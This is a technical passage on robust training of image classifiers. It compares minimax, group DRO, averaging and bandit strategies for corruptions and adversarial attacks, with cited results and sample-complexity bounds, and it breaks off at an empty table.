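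### Weights that follow noise

Weight can also concentrate on one corruption by chance. The loss on a small batch depends on which images are in it, so if the weights are updated after every batch, a corruption will sometimes gain weight only because its last few images were hard.

This problem is severe when some groups are rare. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The two most common kinds made up over 65% of the labels. With only three examples per batch on each processor, many batches contained no examples from several groups. Fodeh and colleagues also fault the ordinary group DRO update because it never gives a group exactly zero weight, its weights can vary widely, and every increase for a hard group reduces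 the weight of the easy ones.

Their method responds to these faults in four steps:

1. It replaces each batch loss with a moving average, (1 − ρ) × old average + ρ × new loss, and leaves the average unchanged when the group is absent.
2. It divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, so the update depends on relative difficulty.
3. It uses a different weight update that can set the weights of easy groups to exactly zero.
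4. It converts the weights into training multipliers between 1 and a ceiling U. Only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1.

Because of the last step, a group with zero weight still counts normally in training. With nine groups, a ceiling of 10 and the exponent of 0.75 they used, a group with a weight of 0.2 gets a multiplier of about 2.6, while groups with a weight of one ninth or less keep a multiplier of 1. The result is a compromise between minimax and average-case training.

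Averaged over the models, STaR-DRO scored 1.08 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 2.20 points higher than group DRO on label F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and wrong labels. Its cross-entropy loss per group was 21.3% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% lower than with group DRO. On average, then, group DRO seems to have reduced the loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning but labelled the messages less well. Fodeh and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these averages how much each change contributed.

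Someone training with corruption models can put every corruption in every batch, which avoids most of this trouble. The moving average is still worth using because it takes almost no computation. If the noise in successive batches is independent and the true loss is steady, the average's standard deviation is √(ρ / (2 − ρ)) times that of a single batch. Fodeh and colleagues lowered ρ from 0.3 to 0.03 during training, which reduces this factor from 0.42 to 0.12. Earlier, Oren and colleagues also needed moving averages to keep training stable, along with a minimum weight for each topic of one tenth of its normal share.

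### Signs in the training log

A large weight on one corruption can be correct. In the one-parameter example with losses x² and 4(x − 1)², the right weights were 2/3 and 1/3, and some families of corruptions need more uneven weights. To tell whether a large weight is justified, the trainer should log the corruption weights, the loss on each corruption for held-out images, and each of those losses minus the specialist's loss on the same corruption.

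| What to look at | Floors differ | Weights react too strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption with the most weight | Stays the same, with a weight that rises towards 1 | Changes repeatedly, or has nearly all the weight despite a tiny lead |
| Its held-out loss | Almost flat and close to its specialist's loss | Falls while its weight is high and rises afterwards |
| Losses on the other corruptions | Rise and stay high | Rise and fall in turn |
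| Largest excess loss | Usually on another corruption | Moves from one corruption to another |
| Repair | Subtract the specialists' losses | Add a penalty, average the losses over time, or reduce the step size |

Network A clearly fits the middle column, with a loss of 0.62 on blur against a floor of 0.6. The right-hand column fits the weights that Bartelds and colleagues plotted for group DRO with XLS-R on set 5, which swung between values near 0 and 1, with one language holding almost all the weight for long periods. With CTC-DRO, only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1, and both languages had low error rates. Japanese, the worst-performing language, always had one of the two largest weights.

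The effective number of corruptions in the training mixture, 1 / Σ w_i², shows how concentrated the weights are over time. It equals m when all m corruptions have equal weight and 1 when a single corruption has all the weight. For the four codebooks of Khan and colleagues, it was 3.98 with the penalty and 1 without it.

Both faults can occur in the same run, as they did in the speech experiments. The trainer should then correct for the floors before choosing λ, because the penalty acts on the differences that remain. Network B's raw losses are 0.65 on blur and 0.15 on tilt, which give blur 99% of the weight at λ = 0.1. Its excess losses are both 0.05, so using them gives equal weights for every λ.

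## When the corruption is chosen separately for every input

Minimax training averages the loss on each corruption over all images and then takes the largest average. An adversary who chooses the corruption separately for each image poses a harder problem. Suppose there are two images, and a network misclassifies only image 1 under corruption A and only image 2 under corruption B. The error rate is 0.5 under either corruption, so the largest average error is 0.5. But the adversary can apply A to image 1 and B to image 2, so the average of the largest errors is 1.

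### How far apart the two worst cases can be

Write ℓ_i(z) for the network's loss on image z under corruption i, so that L_i is its average over images. Since losses are never negative,

max_i L_i ≤ E[ max_i ℓ_i(z) ] ≤ L_1 + … + L_m

The middle quantity is the per-example worst case. If 15 corruptions each cause errors on 2% of images, it can range from 2%, when the same images fail under every corruption, to 30%, when no image fails under more than one. A network with a low per-example worst case therefore has a low loss on every corruption, but the reverse isn't always true.

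The stricter criterion is needed when the choice of corruption depends on the input. A spammer who rewrites each message until it passes the filter makes such a choice, and so does someone who photographs a cheque from several angles and submits the picture in which the reader mistakes a 1 for a 7. It is also needed when there is no opponent but the system sees each object under every condition and a single mistake is serious. If the corruption varies from image to image but is random and unrelated to the content, the expected loss is still at most the largest L_i, so the stricter criterion isn't needed.

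It may be impossible for any network to meet the stricter criterion. Covering any one quarter of a digit usually leaves it readable, but many digits have one quarter that contains the stroke needed to identify them. A network can therefore have a low error rate for each quarter and still have a high per-example error rate, and more training on the worst quarter won't recover the missing stroke.

### Learning with a finite set of corruptions per input

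Feige, Mansour and Schapire analysed this problem in 2015, and Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, extended their results. In their model, each clean input x has a set ρ(x) of at most k corrupted versions. The learner trains on clean labelled examples and can generate all the corrupted versions of each. In use, the adversary sees x and picks one version z from ρ(x), and the learner sees only z. The learner wants a low value of

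Risk(h) = E[ max over z in ρ(x) of loss(h(z), y) ]

The algorithm is the T-round method, except that each training image has its own weights on its k versions instead of sharing corruption weights with all the other images. The learner raises the weights of the versions that the latest classifier got wrong. For 55,000 digits and four corruptions, the algorithm keeps 220,000 weights instead of four, but it doesn't need more rounds, because the regret bound for shared weights applies to each image separately and therefore to the average over images. With errors between 0 and 1, k = 4 and T = 50, the additive term is again about 0.118 at the best step size. As before, the bound assumes that the adversary picks the corruption before the learner draws one of the T classifiers.

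That bound covers only the training images. For new inputs, the theory asks how many examples the learner needs to come within ε of the lowest achievable risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. Feige, Mansour and Schapire's bound for two classes is on the order of

(1/ε⁴) × log(|H| / δ)

where |H| is the number of classifiers the learner can choose from, which has to be finite. Attias and colleagues improved this to the order of

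(1/ε²) × ( k log k × VC(H) + log(1/δ) )

VC(H) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. It can be finite even when there are infinitely many classifiers. Halving ε multiplies the older bound by 16 and the newer one by four, but the newer bound grows slightly faster than linearly in k.

Neither bound is a practical guide to how many images to collect for training a neural network. If the VC dimension is about 800,000, close to the number of weights in the digit reader that Chen and colleagues trained, then for k = 10 and ε = 0.05 the newer bound is about seven billion images, even without its constant factor.

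### Training on the worst of k samples

The usual shortcut with a neural network is to drop the weights on the corruptions and use the current network's losses to select one. For each image in a batch, the training program computes the loss on several corrupted versions and takes a gradient step only on the version with the highest loss. This gives the right gradient for the per-example objective, because the slope of a maximum is the slope of whichever option attains it.

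In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues applied this to rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height. To find the worst combination for each test image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. Under this search, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

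Searching the whole grid of angles and shifts during training would have made training take hundreds of times as long. Following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and shift often missed the worst combinations, because the loss has many separate peaks. Training therefore used the worst of ten random combinations drawn for each image. Finding the worst of the ten requires only the network's outputs, so the method also works for black-box corruption models.

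Average-case training, which adds random rotations and shifts to the training images, largely solved the problem on MNIST but helped only a little on the other two data sets. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 34% accuracy against the grid search, while the best model had 56%. Worst-of-ten training may not account for all of that 22-point gain, because the experiments also included a vote, in which the network classifies several randomly moved copies of the image and returns the most common answer.

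If 10% of the allowed transformations fool the network on some image, a single random transformation has a 10% chance of fooling it, and the worst of ten has a 65% chance. If only 1% fool it, the chances are 1% and just under 10%. Worst-of-k training therefore concentrates on fairly common weaknesses and still misses most rare ones.

Engstrom and colleagues say training takes about six times as long, because each step needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which would make the factor four. With the same assumption, trying all the corruptions in a list of 15 and training on the worst would take about 5.7 times as long as an ordinary step. Training on all 15 versions, as the Composite method does, takes 15 times as long.

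### Averaging over attack types or taking the worst

Most comparisons of average and maximum training use adversarial attacks, which search for the most harmful small change to each image. Types of attack differ in how they measure "small". An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the sizes of the changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of their squares, which lies between the other two. Each type already looks for the worst of an enormous number of changes to each image, but the trainer still has to decide how to combine the types.

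*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two strategies. The average strategy trains on every attacked version of each image, while the maximum strategy trains only on the most harmful version. The experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. The table gives union accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in the pair.

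| Data and attacks | Better specialist | Average | Maximum | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 8.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |

The upper limit is the accuracy that the specialist for the harder attack achieves against that attack. To reach it, a single network would have to match each specialist on its own attack, and fail under the easier attack only on inputs where it also fails under the harder one. Both strategies did far better than a specialist tested against both attacks, but the maximum strategy still fell five to eight points short of the limit.

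The maximum strategy was more accurate in all three comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of more than one point, so the advantage is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, both strategies reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which probably explains why their results were so close. The remaining errors were on new images, and the choice of strategy had little effect on them. The computation for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

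On MNIST, the network trained with the maximum strategy was 89.6% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack and 85.6% accurate under rotations and shifts. Its largest average error was therefore 14.4%, and its per-example error was 16.2%. If the two attacks had caused errors independently, the per-example error would have been 23.3%. Most images that one attack defeated were evidently also vulnerable to the other, so the two worst cases were much closer than in the example with two images.

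### Why one network falls short of the specialists

Tramèr and Boneh also built a problem in which no network can resist two attacks at once, however large it is. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and mean yη, where η is a constant divided by √d. Two attacks then exploit opposite weaknesses:

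- An attacker who may change every feature by 2η can make the weak features look like those of the other class, but hardly moves the strong one.
- An attacker whose changes may add up to 2 can flip the strong feature, but can't noticeably change the combined evidence of many weak ones.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands small changes to every feature but fails when the attacker flips the strong one, while a classifier that relies on the weak features withstands the flip but fails under the small changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's mean error over the two attacks is at least one half, so none does better than one that always gives the same answer. They point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the proof shows only that a conflict can be unavoidable.

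One of their observations suggests that the CIFAR-10 network could have done better. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves black areas at its edges, which are easy to detect. A system that sends pictures with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist would have a mean accuracy of about 77% over the two attacks. The network trained with the average strategy reached 73.0%, so it had not learned this simple rule.

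The results were worse when they combined ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, with a union accuracy of only about 50%. Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which a network makes the attacker's gradients useless without becoming robust. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so a small change to a black pixel didn't affect the loss. The gradient was therefore zero and the search used in training stopped, although a larger change to the same pixel would have caused an error. Attacks that don't use gradients still succeeded.

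Robustness to each attack separately doesn't guarantee robustness to mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation and shift with a weaker ℓ∞ attack, the accuracy of the maximum-trained network fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### When neither simple strategy is reliable

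A year later, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the better strategy depended on the data set. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together. In the table, "worst type" is the accuracy under the attack type that lowered accuracy the most overall, and "union" is the accuracy when the attacker picks the type for each image. All figures are percentages.

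| Training | MNIST, worst type | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, worst type | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 39.2 | 34.9 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Maximum | 51.0 | 42.1 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Merged search | 62.7 | 58.4 | 48.0 | 47.0 |

The maximum strategy beat the average by 7.2 points on MNIST and lost to it by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 test images, both gaps are more than 2.5 standard errors. The three methods rank in the same order on either measure, though the two measures differ by one to nine points.

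Training on the most harmful attack can leave a network more vulnerable to it. Maini and colleagues trace the problem to how the attacks search for harmful changes. Each attack searches within its own limits, without using the other types, and the maximum strategy trains on the most harmful of the three changes found. Because the searches are inexact, that change may not be the true worst case. Masked gradients made the searches especially unreliable on MNIST, where nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy until they faced an attack that doesn't use gradients.

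Their solution, multi steepest descent, merges the three searches. At each step it computes one gradient, tries the best ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 moves from the current point, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This takes three loss evaluations but only one gradient, while three separate searches need three gradients. It beat the better simple strategy by 16.3 points on MNIST and 6.4 on CIFAR-10. It was also easier to tune on MNIST, where about 40% of the settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the settings for the maximum strategy gave a union accuracy above 40%.

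Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a short list of black-box corruptions. The training program can run every corruption on every image and compare the losses, so it finds the worst one exactly. Gradient masking can't affect that search, and a merged search can't improve on it. But an exact search doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good network, and Maini and colleagues suspect that their maximum-trained CIFAR-10 network had settled in a poor local minimum.

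### When the strongest attack takes over

The maximum strategy can also fail when one attack is the most harmful on almost every image. The network then hardly ever trains on the others, much as when one corruption takes all the weight. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with attacks that changed pixel values, warped the image locally, or transformed the whole image, for example by rotating it. As they strengthened the pixel attack used in training, the network trained with the maximum strategy became almost indistinguishable from one trained on the pixel attack alone.

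They compared the two simple strategies with a method that adjusts the weights on the losses at every step. It chooses weights to make the weighted losses as equal as possible, which tends to give a larger loss a smaller weight, the opposite of the minimax rule. A separate setting fixes the total weight on the attacks relative to clean images. All three methods require similar computation per step.

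Sun and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over several strengths of each of the three kinds of attack, then added the three averages to get its score. The table gives the mean and the lowest of the three averages, in per cent. Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object.

| Data | Mean: maximum | Mean: average | Mean: adaptive | Lowest: maximum | Lowest: average | Lowest: adaptive |
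|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.6 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 40.1 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 63.4 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

The average strategy has a higher mean accuracy than the maximum strategy on all three data sets, by 6 to 20 points, and adaptive weights add another 0.6 to 2.4 points. The lowest accuracy is closer to what the maximum strategy is meant to improve, and on that measure the maximum strategy beats the average strategy on MNIST and Caltech-256 but loses on CIFAR-10. The adaptive method has the best lowest accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but the worst on Caltech-256. Averaging therefore does better in the published scores partly because those scores are averages, and none of them is a union accuracy.

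An overly strong attack can also harm training for the average. When Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a stronger pixel attack, the average strategy reduced accuracy on clean images to 56.4%, compared with 71.7% for adaptive weights at one setting. Mean accuracy under attack was 66.0% for the average strategy and 68.0% for adaptive weights. The strengths of the attacks therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the rule for combining them.

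### Choosing one attack type per step

Running every attack on every image becomes too slow as the number of attacks grows. By 2025 and 2026, several training methods chose a single attack type for each batch instead. The multi-norm procedure in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, samples one type per batch. Each step then takes about as long as it would in training against a single attack. But this changes the objective. All the images in a batch get the same attack type, so the adversary can tailor the damage to each image only within that type, and the sampling probabilities act as corruption weights shared by all inputs.

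Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used the largest list of these experiments, with 21 attacks. Besides the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, it includes snow, fog, blur, JPEG artefacts and other visible changes, each tuned to do harm. They treated the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each attack v gets a score

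exp(α R_v) + √( 2 ln N / N_v )

where N is the number of steps so far, N_v is the number of steps that used attack v, and α is a constant. The reward R_v measures how fast the loss on v has been falling, plus an estimate of how training on v has affected the losses on the other attacks. The second term favours attacks that the program has rarely tried. After 1,000 steps, it is 1.18 for an attack used ten times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. The program picks attacks with probabilities proportional to their scores, multiplied by importance weights that the trainer sets.

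This rule rewards progress, whereas multiplicative weights respond to high loss. A corruption that erases the image therefore gets no reward for its own progress, because its loss never falls. An attack that still does a lot of damage can also lose its reward if the network stops improving on it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network that already resisted one kind of attack. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. The table gives the weighted average accuracy (%) across the attacks over five runs, and the average fine-tuning time.

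| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per step, fixed probabilities | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
| One attack per step, favouring those with low accuracy | 51.50 | 27.62 | 56.32 | 2,391 |
| One attack per step, bandit | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 | 2,408 |
| All attacks, average of the losses | 51.46 | 27.43 | 56.33 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, conflicting parts of gradients removed | 52.07 | 28.14 | 57.58 | 47,824 |

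For someone training a network, the most useful result is that fixed random sampling comes within half a point of the full average on all three data sets and takes 40 minutes instead of 13 hours. The bandit improves on random sampling by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on SVHN, and adds less than 1% to the time. Judging by the spread of the five runs, only the SVHN gain is clearly larger than chance.

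On CIFAR-10, the gain also depends on α. With α = 10, the value in the table, the bandit scored 51.79%. With α = 5 or α = 20 it scored about 51.5%, hardly better than random sampling, and with α = 50 it fell to 50.83%. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients gave a slightly higher score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but needed 20 times the computation.

The comparison leaves out the maximum strategy and reports only averages over attacks, so it doesn't show which method protects best against the worst attack. The method closest to minimax training favours attacks under which accuracy is low, and it scored at most 0.4 points higher than fixed probabilities.

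Feoktistov and colleagues also drew one attack per batch according to its weight. They first trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits for one pass through the data, then continued training with common image transformations and a one-step gradient attack. Their optimiser, ALSO, had a higher mean accuracy over the attacks than AdamW with uniform sampling, and beat several other methods for distributionally robust optimisation. It added negligible computing time. They plot the accuracies but don't state the margin.

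Weights designed for the worst case improved the mean, probably because some of the transformations are so mild that the network learns them quickly, and uniform sampling keeps using training steps on them. But this result doesn't show whether the weights improved accuracy on the most harmful attack, which was their purpose.

*RobustVLA* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera pictures and a written instruction and produces movements. The perturbations don't change the task or the correct movement, just as a corrupted digit keeps its label. At each training step, a bandit rule called the upper confidence bound selects the type of perturbation that currently seems most harmful, with a bonus for types it has seldom tried. The motivation is that simple Gaussian noise can be easy to resist, but training on it can do little to prepare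 the model for more complex disturbances. The rule is closer to minimax training than the one Wang and colleagues used, because it selects for harm instead of progress. It could therefore get stuck on a perturbation that no training can overcome, so subtracting the noise floors would matter here too.

### Union accuracy in recent work

Recent papers don't all define robustness to a union of attacks the same way. *S2O* (2026) uses the strict definition, in which an image counts only if the network withstands all three norm attacks, and notes that the result can't exceed the lowest accuracy on any one of them. In *Generalist++* (2025), "union robustness" is the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A network with accuracies of 50% and 70% would score 60% by that definition, but its strict union accuracy would be between 20% and 50%. Scores from the two papers therefore can't go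 in the same ranking.

*S2O* reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 at two settings of the attack strengths. It adds a regularisation term, based on second-order statistics of the network's weights, to an existing method for training against several norms. Worst-case performance thus depends on more than the rule for combining the attacks, and better regularisation can help whichever rule the trainer chooses.

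*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) returns to the idea of sending inputs to specialists, using a network that chooses among several experts according to the input. Its union accuracy over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for the merged search of Maini and colleagues. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the figures were 39.65% and 35.84%. Accuracy on clean images also improved on both data sets. However, the network still misclassified more than four in five CIFAR-100 images under at least one of the three attacks.

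## Testing on new images and on corruptions that were not listed

The minimax guarantee covers the losses the algorithm works with, which usually come from the training images. In use, a digit reader must classify new digits, sometimes with corruptions that were not listed. Even for the listed corruptions, a low worst-case training loss is weaker evidence of good performance on new digits than one might expect.

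### When a network fits every training image

Słowik and Bottou noted that average-case and minimax training are nearly the same once a network fits every training image under every corruption. For example, if the mean training loss over four corruptions is 0.001, the four losses add up to 0.004. The largest can be no higher than that, so minimax training has almost nothing left to improve.

The losses on new images can still differ greatly. Suppose a network has training losses of 0.001 on tilt and 0.002 on blur, but losses of 0.05 and 0.40 on new digits. The multiplicative weights rule uses only the training losses, which differ by 0.001, so it gives blur hardly any extra weight. Raising that weight by hand doesn't help much either, because the gradient is close to zero for an image the network already fits, and multiplying it by a moderately larger weight keeps it close to zero.

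For some linear classifiers, the weights on the training examples have no effect. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the example of logistic regression on two classes that a straight line can separate. Without regularisation, training converges to the line with the widest margin between the classes. Only the examples nearest the line determine its position, so any positive weights lead to the same line.

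### Group DRO with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the label. Each combination of label and cue forms a group:

- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, and very few of the blond people are men.
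- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" appear mostly in contradictions.

The baseline was ordinary training on the average over all examples, which gives large groups the most weight. The table shows the percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
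|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large network weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large network weights | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

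With standard regularisation, average training and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly. Group DRO barely improved the worst group's test accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the result as no improvement in general, but on Waterbirds the gain was 17 points. Both networks fitted the Waterbirds training pictures perfectly, so the gain probably depended on how training reached that fit.

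Strong regularisation stops the network from fitting every training picture, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. On Waterbirds, with a penalty 10,000 times the usual strength, ordinary training reached 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training pictures, while group DRO reached 97.5%. The penalty also brought results on new pictures closer to those on training pictures, so group DRO kept most of this advantage on new pictures. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of ordinary training.

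The middle rows of the table exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the settings that help it hurt ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, the gap in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shrank from 63 points to 28, with ordinary training at 63.7% and group DRO at 91.4%.

Part of that 91.4% came from an adjustment for group size. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on new pictures was 15.4 points lower than on training pictures in the smallest Waterbirds group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. This gave small groups more weight, which raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

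### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues also tried this and reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, much closer to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider search, trying 50 random combinations of settings for every method. They ran each combination five times and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. A fourth data set, CivilComments, contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

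| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO and the two balancing methods differed by more than chance only on MultiNLI. Subsampling did best on Waterbirds, using only 224 of the 4,795 training images. It was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

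The most surprising row is for ordinary training, whose accuracy on Waterbirds is now within 1.6 points of group DRO's. Sagawa and colleagues had found a gap of 28 points. The wider search probably explains much of the change, so any comparison with a lightly tuned baseline may be misleading.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest why MultiNLI is different. Only about 7% of its examples contain one of the negation words, so the misleading cue is mild. Subsampling removes it by discarding over 95% of the data, and balanced sampling with few passes has a similar effect. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights only as far as the losses require.

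In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO with far less data. Eight of their nine data sets had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group. They applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, most of which classified every training image correctly. Accuracy on new images from the worst group rose from 22.3% to 48.4% on average over the nine data sets. It rose by more than 40 points on four of them, but on three others it rose by less than three points or fell.

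Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group did less well, averaging 35.8%. This is only weak evidence against balancing, because on most data sets the method had just 32 images, which the networks usually fitted already. The best average, 63.4%, came from a method that generates altered images to fill the small groups. That method also benefited from a second network trained on unbiased data.

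### What carries over to corruptions

Much of group DRO's advantage over ordinary training comes from correcting imbalances in the training data. An equal mixture of corruptions is already a balanced baseline when every training image goes through every corruption, because each corruption then has the same mix of digits and the type of corruption doesn't help predict the label.

Group DRO should therefore be compared with balanced sampling. Sagawa and colleagues found gains of 3.4, 5.6 and 12.9 points on their three data sets. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, the differences were −0.5, 2.6, 8.4 and −2.1 points. Similar gains are possible for corruptions, but it is unrealistic to expect the 60-point gaps in the first table.

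The lesson about regularisation applies more directly. In Cotter and colleagues' longer MNIST experiment, the networks fitted nearly all the damaged training digits. Random corruptions are harder to fit this closely because the program can draw new noise each time it uses an image. A checkerboard background is the same on every pass, so the network can memorise the damaged images as easily as clean ones.

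The adjustment for group size has no effect when n is the same for every corruption, because C/√n then adds the same amount to every loss and doesn't change which is largest. The trainer can instead update the corruption weights with losses on held-out images. In the example with tilt and blur, the held-out losses of 0.05 and 0.40 would give blur more weight. Regularisation is still necessary, because the extra weight has no effect if the network already fits every blurred training image.

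### How many examples the worst case needs

Learning theory gives a rough idea of how the need for data grows with the number of corruptions. The usual notation is:

- k is the number of distributions, which for a corruption family is the number of corruptions m.
- d is the VC dimension of the available classifiers, a measure of their complexity.
- ε is the amount by which the worst error rate may exceed the lowest achievable one.

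The straightforward method draws about d/ε² examples from each of the k distributions and picks the classifier whose highest error rate on any distribution's examples is lowest. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) compare its total of about dk/ε² examples with the (d + k)/ε² needed by adaptive methods, which draw more examples from the distributions that turn out to be hard.

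With d = 1,000, k = 15 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the straightforward method needs 6 million examples and the adaptive methods need 406,000. A single distribution would need 400,000, so with the adaptive methods the other 14 add only 1.5%.

The reason for the saving is easiest to see when some classifier makes no errors on any distribution. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, describe an approach that goes back to work by Blum and colleagues in 2017:

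1. Train a classifier on an equal mixture of the distributions that are still unsolved, until its average error is at most ε/2. This takes about d/ε examples, however many distributions are in the mixture.
2. At most half of those distributions can have an error above ε, since otherwise the average would exceed ε/2.
3. Test the classifier on about 1/ε examples from each distribution, set aside those on which it does well, and start again with the rest.

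With 16 distributions, five rounds are enough if the tests are accurate. The trainer collects a training set once per round instead of once per distribution, and the tests need few additional examples. The total is on the order of (d + k)/ε examples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Different distributions may end up with different classifiers, so a trainer who needs a single one has to combine them, for example by a majority vote.

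When no classifier is perfect, the number of training examples needed depends on ν, the lowest achievable worst error rate. Zhang and Zhou prove a bound of about (d + k)(ν + ε)/ε². If ν is 2% in the example, the bound is about 28,000 training examples instead of 406,000.

When programs generate the corruptions, the trainer can get most of the saving in labelled data without an adaptive method. The same clean images can go through all 15 corruptions, so one set of about 400,000 labelled images is enough to estimate the error rate under each. Making all 15 estimates reliable at once adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of corruptions. The trainer still has to process 6 million corrupted images, but this takes extra computing time, not extra labelling. Adaptive methods save more when each corruption needs its own labelled images, as with 15 real scanners.

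Adapting also takes time if each round requires collecting new pictures. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many rounds are necessary. One of its proofs uses distributions of very unequal difficulty. In a simplified version with 100 distributions, one distribution needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each, and 89 need ten each, but nobody knows in advance which are which.

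| Rounds | Examples drawn | Total |
|---|---|---|
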